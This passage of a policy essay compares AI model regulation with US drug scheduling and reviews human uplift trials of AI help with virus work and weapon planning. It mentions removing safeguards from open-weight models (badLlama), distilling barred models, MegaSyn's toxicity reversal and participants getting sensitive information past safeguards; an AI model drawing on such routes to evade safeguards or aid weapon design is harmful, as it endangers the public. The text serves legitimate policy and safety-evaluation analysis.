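Two more hypothetical models, Splicer and Splicer Plus, are equally skilled at designing dangerous changes to viruses. Splicer does nothing else, while Splicer Plus also drafts letters, fills in spreadsheets and books travel. Nobody accepts virus design as a use of either model, and neither is safe to use even under supervision.

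Officials can bar Splicer but not Splicer Plus, although an attacker could get the same help from either. Splicer Plus may well be the greater risk, because far more people would have accounts and the developer would have to pick out a few dangerous requests from millions of requests for letters and spreadsheets. The rule would also give developers a reason to add office software to a weapon-design tool.

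Drug law largely prevents manufacturers from avoiding Schedule I by mixing a banned substance with a useful one. Unless the law makes an exception, the Schedule I entry for hallucinogens covers any mixture or preparation containing "any quantity" of a listed substance. Cough syrup containing LSD would therefore fall under Schedule I, however well it treated coughs. The AI version of the test would classify the whole model rather than each capability, so any useful capability could keep the model out of Schedule I.

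### Thresholds and weighing

The bundling problem would matter less if officials had to weigh Splicer Plus's office work against the danger, but none of the three findings requires this. Mikos makes the same complaint about drugs, because accepted medical use is a yes-or-no finding that does not depend on how serious the illness is or whether patients have another treatment.

The AI version has another imbalance because its first finding counts only uplift, while its second counts any accepted use, even one that a safer model could serve equally well. If last year's harmless model teaches algebra as well as Mentor, pupils gain nothing from using Mentor instead, but the tutoring still keeps it out of Schedule I.

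Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a weighing test that shows what the thresholds leave out. It multiplies two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

The targetedness ratio measures how well a restriction hits misuse and spares legitimate use:

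(share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Their prose definition inverts this second ratio, but the equation and the reasoning around it are clear. A higher product means a better case for the restriction.

In this invented example, Mentor receives one misuse for every 100,000 legitimate requests. A legitimate request is worth $10 on average, and a misuse does $2 million of damage on average. The value ratio is (1 ÷ 100,000) × (2,000,000 ÷ 10), or 2, so the model does twice as much harm as good. Restricting the model to research stops all the legitimate requests and all the misuse, which gives a targetedness ratio of 1 and a product of 2. A filter that blocks 80 percent of misuses and 2 percent of legitimate requests has a targetedness ratio of 40 and a product of 80.

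| Rule for Mentor | Value of legitimate use | Harm from misuse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Research only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Filter | $980,000 | $400,000 | +$580,000 |

The Schedule I test rules out the second row because Mentor has an accepted use, and would do so even if each misuse cost $2 billion. Scout, an invented model that searches for new antibiotics, does the same $2 million of harm through misuse, but its legitimate use is worth $5 million. If Scout is too new to have an accepted use, and nobody yet accepts it as safe under supervision, officials can bar it and lose $3 million of net benefit. In both cases the test favours the worse outcome.

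Weighing benefits against harms also has problems. Before release, nobody knows how many misuses there will be, and if the misuse involves a virus, the average harm depends almost entirely on one rare catastrophe. Anderljung and Hazell partly allow for this by arguing that severe harm may justify burdensome precautions even where the benefits are greater overall. A threshold is easier to apply and harder to manipulate with optimistic estimates. Those are good reasons to have thresholds, but they do not justify the Schedule I threshold, which a model can pass with any useful application, however minor.

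Mikos's proposal to weigh the three drug findings together doesn't solve the problem either. He designed it to move mild drugs without an accepted use out of Schedule I. Moving a dangerous drug with an accepted use into Schedule I would contradict the second finding, which is that the drug has no accepted medical use.

### The work done by "medical"

A single accepted use is less of a loophole in drug law because the use has to be medical. Congress's findings in section 801 of the U.S. Code recognise that many controlled drugs have "a useful and legitimate medical purpose". Recreational use cannot keep a drug out of Schedule I, however common it is.

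Industrial value doesn't count either. In 2000 Congress noted that the body quickly converts two "common industrial chemicals", one of them gamma butyrolactone (GBL), into the sedative GHB. A factory's need for GBL is not a medical use, so it could not have defeated a Schedule I finding. Congress separately put GBL on a list of chemicals that people use to make controlled drugs. Splicer Plus's spreadsheets, like the factory's need for GBL, are a real benefit that has nothing to do with the reason for control. The AI version lets them count because it drops the word "medical".

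The word also implies that the acceptance that matters is the medical community's. State boards can discipline that community's licensed members. Nobody has equivalent standing to accept a use of AI models on everyone's behalf.

The word "medical" also helps to separate use from abuse. Mikos describes drug abuse as the non-medical use of hazardous drugs, so under drug law few uses are neither medical nor abusive. Anderljung and Hazell define AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and acknowledge that people will disagree about what is harmful. Many uses of AI, such as planning a holiday with a chatbot, are neither professional use nor misuse. Anyone who replaces "medical" with a term for AI has to decide whether such ordinary uses count.

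In place of accepted medical use, Congress could count any lawful use, only use by licensed professionals, or only uses that need the dangerous capability itself. Anderljung and Hazell discuss two systems that help to distinguish these options. DeepNude is an app that removes people's clothing in photographs. MegaSyn is a drug-discovery program that generates new molecules, normally rewarding expected medical activity and penalising expected toxicity. In 2021 two researchers made it reward toxicity instead by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the modified program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

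| System | Any lawful use | Licensed professional use | Use that needs the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Yes | Yes, by teachers | Only if virologists need its virus skill |
| A tool that only finds software flaws | Yes | Probably not | Yes, by security teams |
| MegaSyn | Yes | Probably not | Yes, by drug researchers |
| DeepNude | Yes, on a consenting adult's own photographs | No | Probably not |

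Lawful use is far too generous a standard, since even DeepNude would pass. Professional use is closer to the drug statute but gives strange results, because states license teachers and lawyers, while most programmers and research chemists need no licence. A program that finds cancer drugs could fail, while Mentor could pass because teachers use it. Congress could create new licences, but officials would learn nothing about Mentor's skill with viruses from a licence to teach algebra.

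The last substitute works best. Under it, office work could not keep Splicer Plus out of Schedule I, because office work doesn't need virus design. But it would not bar many of the most worrying systems. MegaSyn's accepted use depends on its dangerous knowledge, because a program has to predict toxicity to avoid it. Even the reversed version might help researchers develop treatments for new toxins, a purpose for which Anderljung and Hazell would allow access by approval. Similarly, programmers need to recognise a software flaw to repair it. The substitute would put such systems in Schedule II, with supervised access for people who need the dangerous capability, which seems the right result if supervision works.

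### What should officials classify?

The Schedule I test makes most sense for narrow tools built for harm. Anderljung and Hazell list DeepNude's capability among those that "we simply should prefer not to exist", and they think models built to strip watermarks from AI-generated images are also likely to do more harm than good. They argue that a restriction does good when it destroys the value of such a tool. DeepNude has no accepted use, such as office work, to weigh against its harm. Research-only access also suits it, since people who build detectors for fake images need examples to study.

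This defence covers few systems. General image models can produce pictures like DeepNude's, which is why OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2. Once a general model can make such pictures, its many harmless uses defeat the second finding again.

A stronger defence is that officials should classify something other than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company, such as one that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That may be a sensible way to decide who owes safety duties, but accepted use is not a property of companies, so the second finding could not apply to them. Officials could instead classify uses, allowing tutoring and forbidding virus design, but the test would then become a list of forbidden uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could foresee the uses of frontier models,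 and point out that users can rarely detect a danger that arose in training.

The last option is to apply the test to each capability. For a capability *c*, the condition becomes H(c) ∧ ¬∃u A(c, u) ∧ ¬S(c), and a developer could deploy any model that had no barred capabilities. This approach is much closer to the "any quantity" rule for hallucinogens. Splicer and Splicer Plus would be treated the same, and Mentor could still teach algebra if its developer removed the virus capability.

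Its defenders would have to show that officials can tell whether a model has the capability. This is fairly easy for drugs, because section 812 lists substances by name, often with their salts and isomers, and a laboratory can test a powder for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of models are still unclear and contested. A model can perform better with more computing time or when a developer connects it to other software. They also describe a company with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has the data. Together the models might pose a danger that neither fully poses alone, and testing each one separately could miss it.

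Officials would also have to choose how specifically to describe the capability, and that choice can decide the outcome in advance. "Biology" has thousands of accepted uses. "Predicting which mutations help a virus spread" may have a few, in vaccine research. "Designing a virus for an attack" has none, by definition. Someone could therefore pick a narrow description to bar a model or a broad one to release it, a freedom officials don't have when they classify a molecule. The fairest approach is probably to describe what the model can do without mentioning anyone's intentions, but then many dangerous capabilities have an accepted use.

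Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous capability triggers a ban, developers have a reason not to look for it, and the public currently depends on those developers for much of what it knows about the risks. A law could require outsiders to test models, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to do it properly.

Finally, the capability has to be separable from the rest of the model. If a developer cannot remove Mentor's virus skill without ruining its ability to teach biology, banning the skill also bans the biology tutor. If the developer can only hide the skill, and users can recover it, the model still contains what officials meant to ban.

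## Drugs that sit in two schedules, and rules for new variants

US drug law sometimes puts one substance in more than one schedule. Tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the compound in cannabis that makes people high, is in Schedule I as a raw chemical, Schedule II as the prescription liquid Syndros and Schedule III as the prescription capsule Marinol. Split scheduling is the best answer in drug law to the objection that a single accepted use is enough to keep something out of Schedule I. Officials could likewise let schools use a filtered version of Mentor, the hypothetical tutor that can also guide someone through producing a virus, and restrict the original to research.

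The reply depends on how the law assigns the accepted use. THC in a Marinol capsule is the same molecule as THC in a dealer's jar, and both would probably relieve nausea. Drug law nevertheless credits the accepted use to the approved product alone. For a version *v* of a model, the condition for barring it would be

H(v) ∧ ¬∃u A(v, u) ∧ ¬S(v)

where A(v, u) has to mean that someone with authority has accepted *v* for the use *u*, and not merely that *v* would do the job. The unfiltered Mentor teaches algebra at least as well as the filtered one, so if competence were enough, both would stay out of Schedule I. The split therefore needs a body that accepts versions one at a time, as the FDA does for medicines. Alternatively, Congress could provide that a use doesn't count in favour of a risky version when a safer one would serve equally well.

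### Splitting by formulation

In 2000, Congress had the sedative GHB placed in Schedule I and any FDA-approved medicine containing it placed in Schedule III. The FDA approved the first such medicine, sodium oxybate (the sodium salt of GHB), in 2002 for patients with narcolepsy.

Police can enforce the line between the approved GHB medicine and Schedule I GHB because the medicine has a known manufacturer, a fixed formula and a labelled bottle, and because the FDA allows only certified pharmacies to supply it, and only to enrolled patients. Chemistry does little to separate the two. Anyone who deals in the medicine illegally still faces the penalties for Schedule I GHB. Marinol contains THC in sesame oil inside a soft capsule, which also makes it physically awkward to smoke or inject. Syndros contains THC in an alcohol-based liquid that is easier to misuse, which probably explains its stricter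 schedule.

The closest AI counterpart is a filtered version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests or was trained without the dangerous material. Officials could identify an approved version even more reliably than a medicine, because a short digital fingerprint computed from the file of weights changes if anyone alters a single number in the file.

The physical barrier is a poor analogy for safeguards on an open-weight model. THC has to be extracted from each capsule separately, but someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model only has to do it once and can then publish the result for everyone else. A filter on open weights would therefore have to resist the most skilled person who ever attacks it. A hosted model is closer to the capsule, because its users have to get past the filter with each request. It would take experiments to find out whether developers can remove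 a skill so thoroughly that nobody can restore it.

### Splitting by concentration

Under a definition that Congress adopted in 2018, cannabis counted as lawful hemp if it contained no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating form, and as marijuana if it contained more. The line was enforceable because competent laboratories get much the same answer when they measure the concentration. But it was not a good line, because the definition counted only one molecule. Companies therefore sold similar compounds, such as delta-8 THC, and hemp flower rich in a compound that turns into delta-9 THC when someone lights the flower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), Congress voted in November 2025 to count total THC instead, with the change scheduled for November 2026, about eight years after the 2018 definition.

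The 2026 action on kratom draws a more careful line. Kratom is the leaf of a South-East Asian tree, and people in the United States use it for pain, for energy and to wean themselves off opioids. Its main active compound is mitragynine, but it also contains a little 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which acts on the same brain receptors as morphine. Manufacturers can convert mitragynine into 7-OH, and shops sell the result in tablets and gummies far stronger than the leaf. Cara reports in *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* (2026) that the American Kratom Association, a trade group, supports a ban on these synthetic products.

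DEA's first proposal, in July, set the limit for leaf at 0.05 percent 7-OH. For processed products such as extracts and pills, the limit was 0.05 percent or 1 milligram in the item, as the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) explains. After the health department, HHS (2026), had twice asked the public for comments on the threshold, DEA rewrote it. Under the order described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026), a product falls into Schedule I if it meets either of two conditions:

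- it contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH, of a related opioid called mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), or of the two together, per gram of solid or millilitre of liquid;
- it contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI.

Because of the ratio, manufacturers can't avoid Schedule I just by diluting a product. A 20-millilitre drink with 10 milligrams of 7-OH has 0.5 milligrams per millilitre, which is below the concentration limit. But if the drink contains no mitragynine, its ratio is zero and it is still in Schedule I.

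The ratio may also catch some ordinary kratom, because leaf can pass only if 7-OH is below about 1 percent of its alkaloids (the family of active compounds). Cara puts 7-OH at around 2 percent of the alkaloids in natural leaf, which leaves at most 98 percent for mitragynine and a ratio of no more than 49. DEA's own figure is less than 2 percent, or only traces, so much of the leaf on sale may pass.

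MGPI had already shown how hard it is to set a limit of zero. In August DEA put it in Schedule I at any concentration because the agency believed it came from a laboratory, not the plant. The trade group went to court, and Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares* reports that it wanted an exemption for compounds that occur naturally in the leaf. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) reports that by October HHS had found evidence of traces in some botanical products and recommended a threshold for MGPI too. A rule against any virology skill in an AI model would have the same problem, since any model that has learned biology has some.

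The nearest AI equivalent is a capability threshold, such as a maximum score on a test of whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work. The equivalence is weak for three reasons. First, the score varies with the testers' effort and tools, while the amount of 7-OH in a tablet is the same whoever measures it.

Second, concentration has no useful meaning for a general-purpose model. A weak kratom product is safer because the customer has to swallow a lot of it to get a large dose. Splicer Plus, the virus-design model with added office software, is diluted in the sense that most of its skills are harmless, but a user can go straight to the dangerous one. The threshold would have to limit the dangerous skill itself, regardless of what else the model could do, just as July's cap limited 7-OH in pills to 1 milligram per item.

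Third, a model just below the threshold may be a good starting point for making one above it. Kratom poses the same problem, because manufacturers make 7-OH from mitragynine in the lawful leaf. But they need a chemical factory and fresh leaf for every batch, while a person who retrains an open-weight model only has to get the file once.

The choice of what to measure also matters, as the hemp definition showed. The Future of Life Institute's top tier depends partly on the number of computing operations, which inspectors could count fairly easily. Developers would then have a reason to get the same capability from less computing. Businesses also lobby over where the threshold is set. *DEA to schedule 7-OH and related substances*, from the charity Partnership to End Addiction, calls the kratom action a big win for sellers of the natural leaf, who had been losing customers to 7-OH companies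 and had campaigned for a ban. Their lobbying does not make the ban wrong, but established AI companies would have similar reasons to favour a threshold that covered their competitors.

### Splitting by channel

The April 2026 order on medical marijuana assigns schedules almost entirely without regard to chemistry. It moved two categories to Schedule III: FDA-approved products made from the plant, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. Unlicensed marijuana stayed in Schedule I, even if it was the same strain and strength. Synthetically derived THC stayed there too. The approved-product category has little immediate effect, since the order leaves Marinol and Syndros in their existing schedules and the category seems to cover only medicines that the FDA approves in future.

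This line can be enforced by checking documents. According to CRB Monitor's *Rescheduling of Medical Marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III*, a compliance firm's summary, DEA must treat a business's state licence as conclusive evidence that state law authorises it, and must then register the business unless that would be inconsistent with the public interest. Instead of a prescription, patients need a certificate with their name and address, a date and the name of the practitioner who issued it.

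The order told DEA to decide early applications within six months. By the end of October, nearly 7,000 businesses had applied in time (Angell, *Nearly 7,000 Marijuana Businesses Have Applied For Federal Protections*, 2026), and DEA had registered a little over 900 of them, about 13 percent, in seven states. *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries* (Hasse, 2026) reports that DEA gave the remaining applicants until November 29 to clean up their supply chains. By November 11, DEA had rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*, 2026).

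The main trouble is that many of these businesses also serve recreational customers. California separated its medical licences from its adult-use ones to help its shops register, but DEA then challenged how the state documents its patients, as the lawyer Gilmore (2026) describes in *California Built a Path to DEA Registration. Is the DEA Closing It?* Schauer (2026), writing for an association of state cannabis regulators in *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty*, warns that even with a clean separation, many states will not have enough growers, manufacturers and shops to sustain either a DEA-registered market or a state-only one.

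The order also faces court challenges from opposing sides. In *Petition for Review* (2026), Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which opposes legalisation, and an association of drug-testing companies ask judges to set the order aside. MMJ BioPharma Labs (2026) filed a second petition later in May. Marijuana businesses have challenged the restrictions that came with rescheduling, and DEA defended those restrictions in a brief on November 23, according to Angell's *DEA Pushes Back Against Marijuana Businesses' Legal Challenges To New Rescheduling Rules* (2026).

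The *Texas Law Review* essay *Disentangling Drug Rescheduling, Decriminalization, and Legalization* points out that even after a business registers, its state-licensed marijuana is still an unapproved drug under the separate law on marketing medicines. The essay also finds the order unclear about plants that patients grow at home. The order arguably covers these plants, in which case the patients might have to register with DEA.

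The AI counterpart is a vetted access channel that lets approved users reach a model the public cannot. This arrangement suits a hosted model better than it suits marijuana, because a dispensary can't track the drug after selling it, while a developer can log every request and close an account in the middle of a job. Schauer's shortage is also less likely, because the same servers can supply both groups of users.

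DEA could rely on state agencies that already licensed growers and dispensaries, but no comparable system certifies who is a genuine vaccine researcher or security engineer, so the AI developer or a new agency would have to build one. California's difficulty would recur wherever a company built one product on the model and sold it to both hospitals and the public. Vetted users can also pass on what they get. A patient might give away a few grams of marijuana, whereas a working method for breaking into a bank's software can be copied and used by many thieves.

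### Emergency orders

All three splits assume that officials know what they are classifying. New drugs often reach shops before officials know what they are. DEA can temporarily put such a drug in Schedule I when it poses an imminent hazard. In *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), its August order on MGPI and two related opioids, MGM-15 and MGM-16, DEA notes that the statute does not require it to consider accepted medical use in such a case. DEA considered it anyway and found none. An AI version of this power would not require officials to consider accepted use, so it would avoid the main defect of the Schedule I test. But it would be crude, because a temporary order can only put a substance in Schedule I. If officials found a new danger in Mentor, they could not order a few months of extra supervision and would have to remove the tutor from every school.

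Emergency scheduling usually follows a record of harm. The law firm Venable's *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025) argued that laboratory evidence of opioid activity was not enough to show an imminent hazard, because earlier emergency actions had followed deaths, police seizures and hospital visits. Evidence of harm from 7-OH has since grown. Poison centres recorded 901 exposures in the first half of 2026, up from 593 in all of 2025.

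MGM-16 is the more interesting case for AI because DEA had no evidence that anyone had sold it to consumers. The agency had animal studies that indicated the drug was a potent opioid, online posts by people who wanted to take it, and one website that listed it for future sale. DEA reasoned that banning MGM-15 alone would leave "a regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit". So officials can act before a substance has any record of abuse if it closely resembles one that has such a record. By analogy, an AI agency might act against an unreleased model because its predecessor had already helped people do harm. That reasoning would not apply to a model with an entirely new dangerous skill, since it would have no such predecessor.

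The 30-day notice period makes the power look fast, but the MGM-15 case took most of a year.

| Date | Step | Time since first sale |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | MGM-15 appears in consumer products | — |
| December 15, 2025 | DEA notifies HHS | About 3 months |
| January 20, 2026 | HHS replies that it has no objection | About 4 months |
| July 6, 2026 | DEA publishes its notice | About 10 months |
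| August 26, 2026 | The ban takes effect | About 11 months |

Action on 7-OH has taken longer. HHS recommended it in July 2025, and the order is due to take effect more than sixteen months later, on December 9, 2026. DEA first tried to ban 7-OH and mitragynine together in 2016, but gave up after kratom users and others objected.

AI companies release models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, all before DEA had sent its first letter about MGM-15. An AI agency could probably move faster than DEA, since it could test a model in days and would not have to wait for toxicology reports. But it could not safely copy the month's notice, which gives shops time to clear their shelves of a drug but would give everyone time to download an open-weight model. A hosted model is easier, because the developer could suspend access on the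 day of the order. Most people would probably lose interest in the model before the two-year order expired.

### Chemical analogues and modified copies

Prosecutors can use the Federal Analogue Act of 1986 against a new drug that has not yet been scheduled. A substance is an analogue if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II and its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater. Instead of proving the effect, prosecutors may show that the seller claimed or intended it. Most courts require proof of similar structure in every case, although the statute's punctuation allows other readings. If the seller intended people to consume the analogue, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug.

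Sellers have long tried to escape that last condition with labels. DEA found that companies often advertised the kratom derivatives as "not intended for human consumption", although many of the MGPI products on sale were fruit-flavoured chewable tablets. Congress has since provided that such a label alone does not defeat a prosecution. The Supreme Court also limited the Act's reach in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), holding that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made it an analogue.

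Because similarity has to be decided in each trial, DEA still prefers to schedule drugs directly. Chemists kept producing new variants of fentanyl, and by February 2018 the agency had temporarily scheduled 17 of them, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. It then temporarily banned the whole class, defined by chemical structure. The class includes thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects, so DEA apparently could not make the findings required for a permanent ban. Congress extended the temporary ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. A class-wide ban stops manufacturers from evading the law by making another variant in the class, but it also bans chemicals that may be harmless or medically useful.

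The same problem is more acute for AI models, because someone with the weights can make a modified copy in an afternoon. Some variants are easy to cover. Drug orders routinely include the salts and isomers of a listed substance, and an AI order could likewise include compressed copies of a model and copies in other file formats, which behave much like the original.

Retraining is harder to deal with because a structural test, which would compare the retrained model's weights with the original's, would often give the wrong answer. Llama and badLlama, the version from which outsiders removed the safeguards, have very similar weights but respond very differently to dangerous requests. If the original model were in Schedule I, the test would also cover a copy from which someone had carefully removed the dangerous skill. It would miss a new model trained on the barred model's answers, a technique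 called distillation, because such a model can acquire the skill while its weights have nothing measurable in common with the original's. Requiring both similar structure and similar effect, as most courts do for drugs, would therefore exempt distilled models, even though distillation is one of the easiest ways to copy a barred model.

An AI analogue rule would work better if it tested for effect and treated shared weights as evidence of that effect. This would require running the capability tests on each suspect copy, with the same uncertainty about tools and effort. The knowledge requirement would also matter more, because a chemist who alters fentanyl usually knows what the product is for, while a hobbyist who retrains a downloaded model to write better poetry may not know that it can still explain how to grow a virus.

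## What trials and usage records show about misuse potential and accepted uses

A rule based on AI models' effects needs a way to measure those effects. Congress never defined a drug's "potential for abuse", but researchers have measured it for decades, and the FDA expects companies to submit the results when they apply to sell new drugs that act on the brain. The nearest AI equivalents are trials in which people attempt a task related to serious harm, some with a model and some without, and the records that AI companies keep of what their customers do. The trials are mainly evidence about misuse potential, while the records are mainly evidence about accepted use, though officials could easily misread the records as evidence about misuse as well.

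### How researchers measure a drug's potential for abuse

The FDA's guidance for companies, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs*, covers studies in recreational drug users, tests of thinking and performance, studies of physical dependence, and data on illicit use once the drug is on the market. In a typical study with recreational users, volunteers take the new drug, a placebo and a drug already known to be abused on different days, without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each one. According to Pink Sheet's *Drugs With Abuse Potential Should Recruit Two Types Of Patients For Trials*, the FDA wants trials of such drugs to include both healthy people who have never taken drugs of this kind and experienced users of the same class of drug. To study dependence, researchers look for withdrawal symptoms when people stop taking the drug.

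Besides laboratory results, the evidence includes reports from police, poison centres, emergency departments and medical examiners, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Assessing New Drug Abuse Potential*, a law firm's summary. The drug company compiles all this evidence in its application and proposes a schedule.

Participants in these studies take the drug, which is the behavior that worries officials. Most of the harm would fall on them, and researchers can keep the dose safe. Nobody can run the equivalent study for AI, because it would mean recruiting people who want to build a weapon and letting them try. Researchers instead recruit students or scientists with no bad intentions, give them a harmless substitute task or ask for a written plan, and estimate from the results what a malicious person could do. A control group with only internet access replaces the placebo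 group, but its members know they have no chatbot.

The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. The objection is fair, since a model that gives confident but wrong advice could leave a would-be attacker worse off than a search engine would.

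### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do successful laboratory work.

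*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that together modelled the production of a harmless virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

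Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

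Other measures favoured the models slightly. About 69 percent of the people with models grew cells to the required standard, against 55 percent of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

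Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work, may explain why models that beat virologists on paper didn't help more. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also often given incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave better answers. Incorrect advice is therefore less of an obstacle now than in the 2025 trial, but only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed.

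*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The argument is based on the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. The Active Site results partly support it. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was thought to be hard to learn without a teacher, but very few participants in either group completed the later tasks.

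Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the tests, and novices with models did better than the experts on three. That comparison may be unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

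The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, which suggests that people will get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. About 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time. The design was looser than Active Site's, since ten of the novices alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order and a few found some of the test questions online.

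The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. An official could fairly conclude that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers. The first finding requires more, because it concerns serious harm that would otherwise be much more difficult, and none of these novices had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

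Both studies also show that such evidence quickly goes out of date. Active Site's participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and Zhang's got access to Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session and warned against treating their estimate as a worst case for newer models. Fentanyl has not changed since researchers first gave it to volunteers, so a drug agency can rely on old studies in a way that an AI agency could not.

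### Developers' own trials

As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial of this kind with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people. Other developers have since reported trials, and Amazon's is by far the largest.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 people who had little or no relevant scientific training. Each wrote a plan for a hypothetical attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One group had an internet search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the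 plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as "material" only if a score rose by at least 10 percent of the scale, the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and both conditions held for new plans and for revised ones.

| Type of weapon | Plans made with the model's help | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
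|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The results in the chemical row suggest that a model's answers alone are not enough to judge its misuse potential. Experts rated most of the instruction as good as that of a teacher with a doctorate, but the plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter. On a second test the model no longer crossed the threshold, so officials would have reached opposite findings about the two versions.

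A threshold fixed in advance is better than DEA's undefined "high" potential for abuse. But the choice of 10 percent is still a judgement, and a stricter or looser figure could change the outcome. The scores are also experts' guesses about whether a plan would work, because nobody carried one out.

Anthropic ran smaller trials with more skilled people before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people who had only the internet. Ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a procedure without any of these errors. Anthropic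 had said it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable.

The groups were small, so the averages are rough. In a previous trial, people using Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 errors, which would make the newer model less helpful. However, they had four days to do their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three, which may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the tool saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it tended to suggest needlessly complicated methods and stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and one said some of its suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

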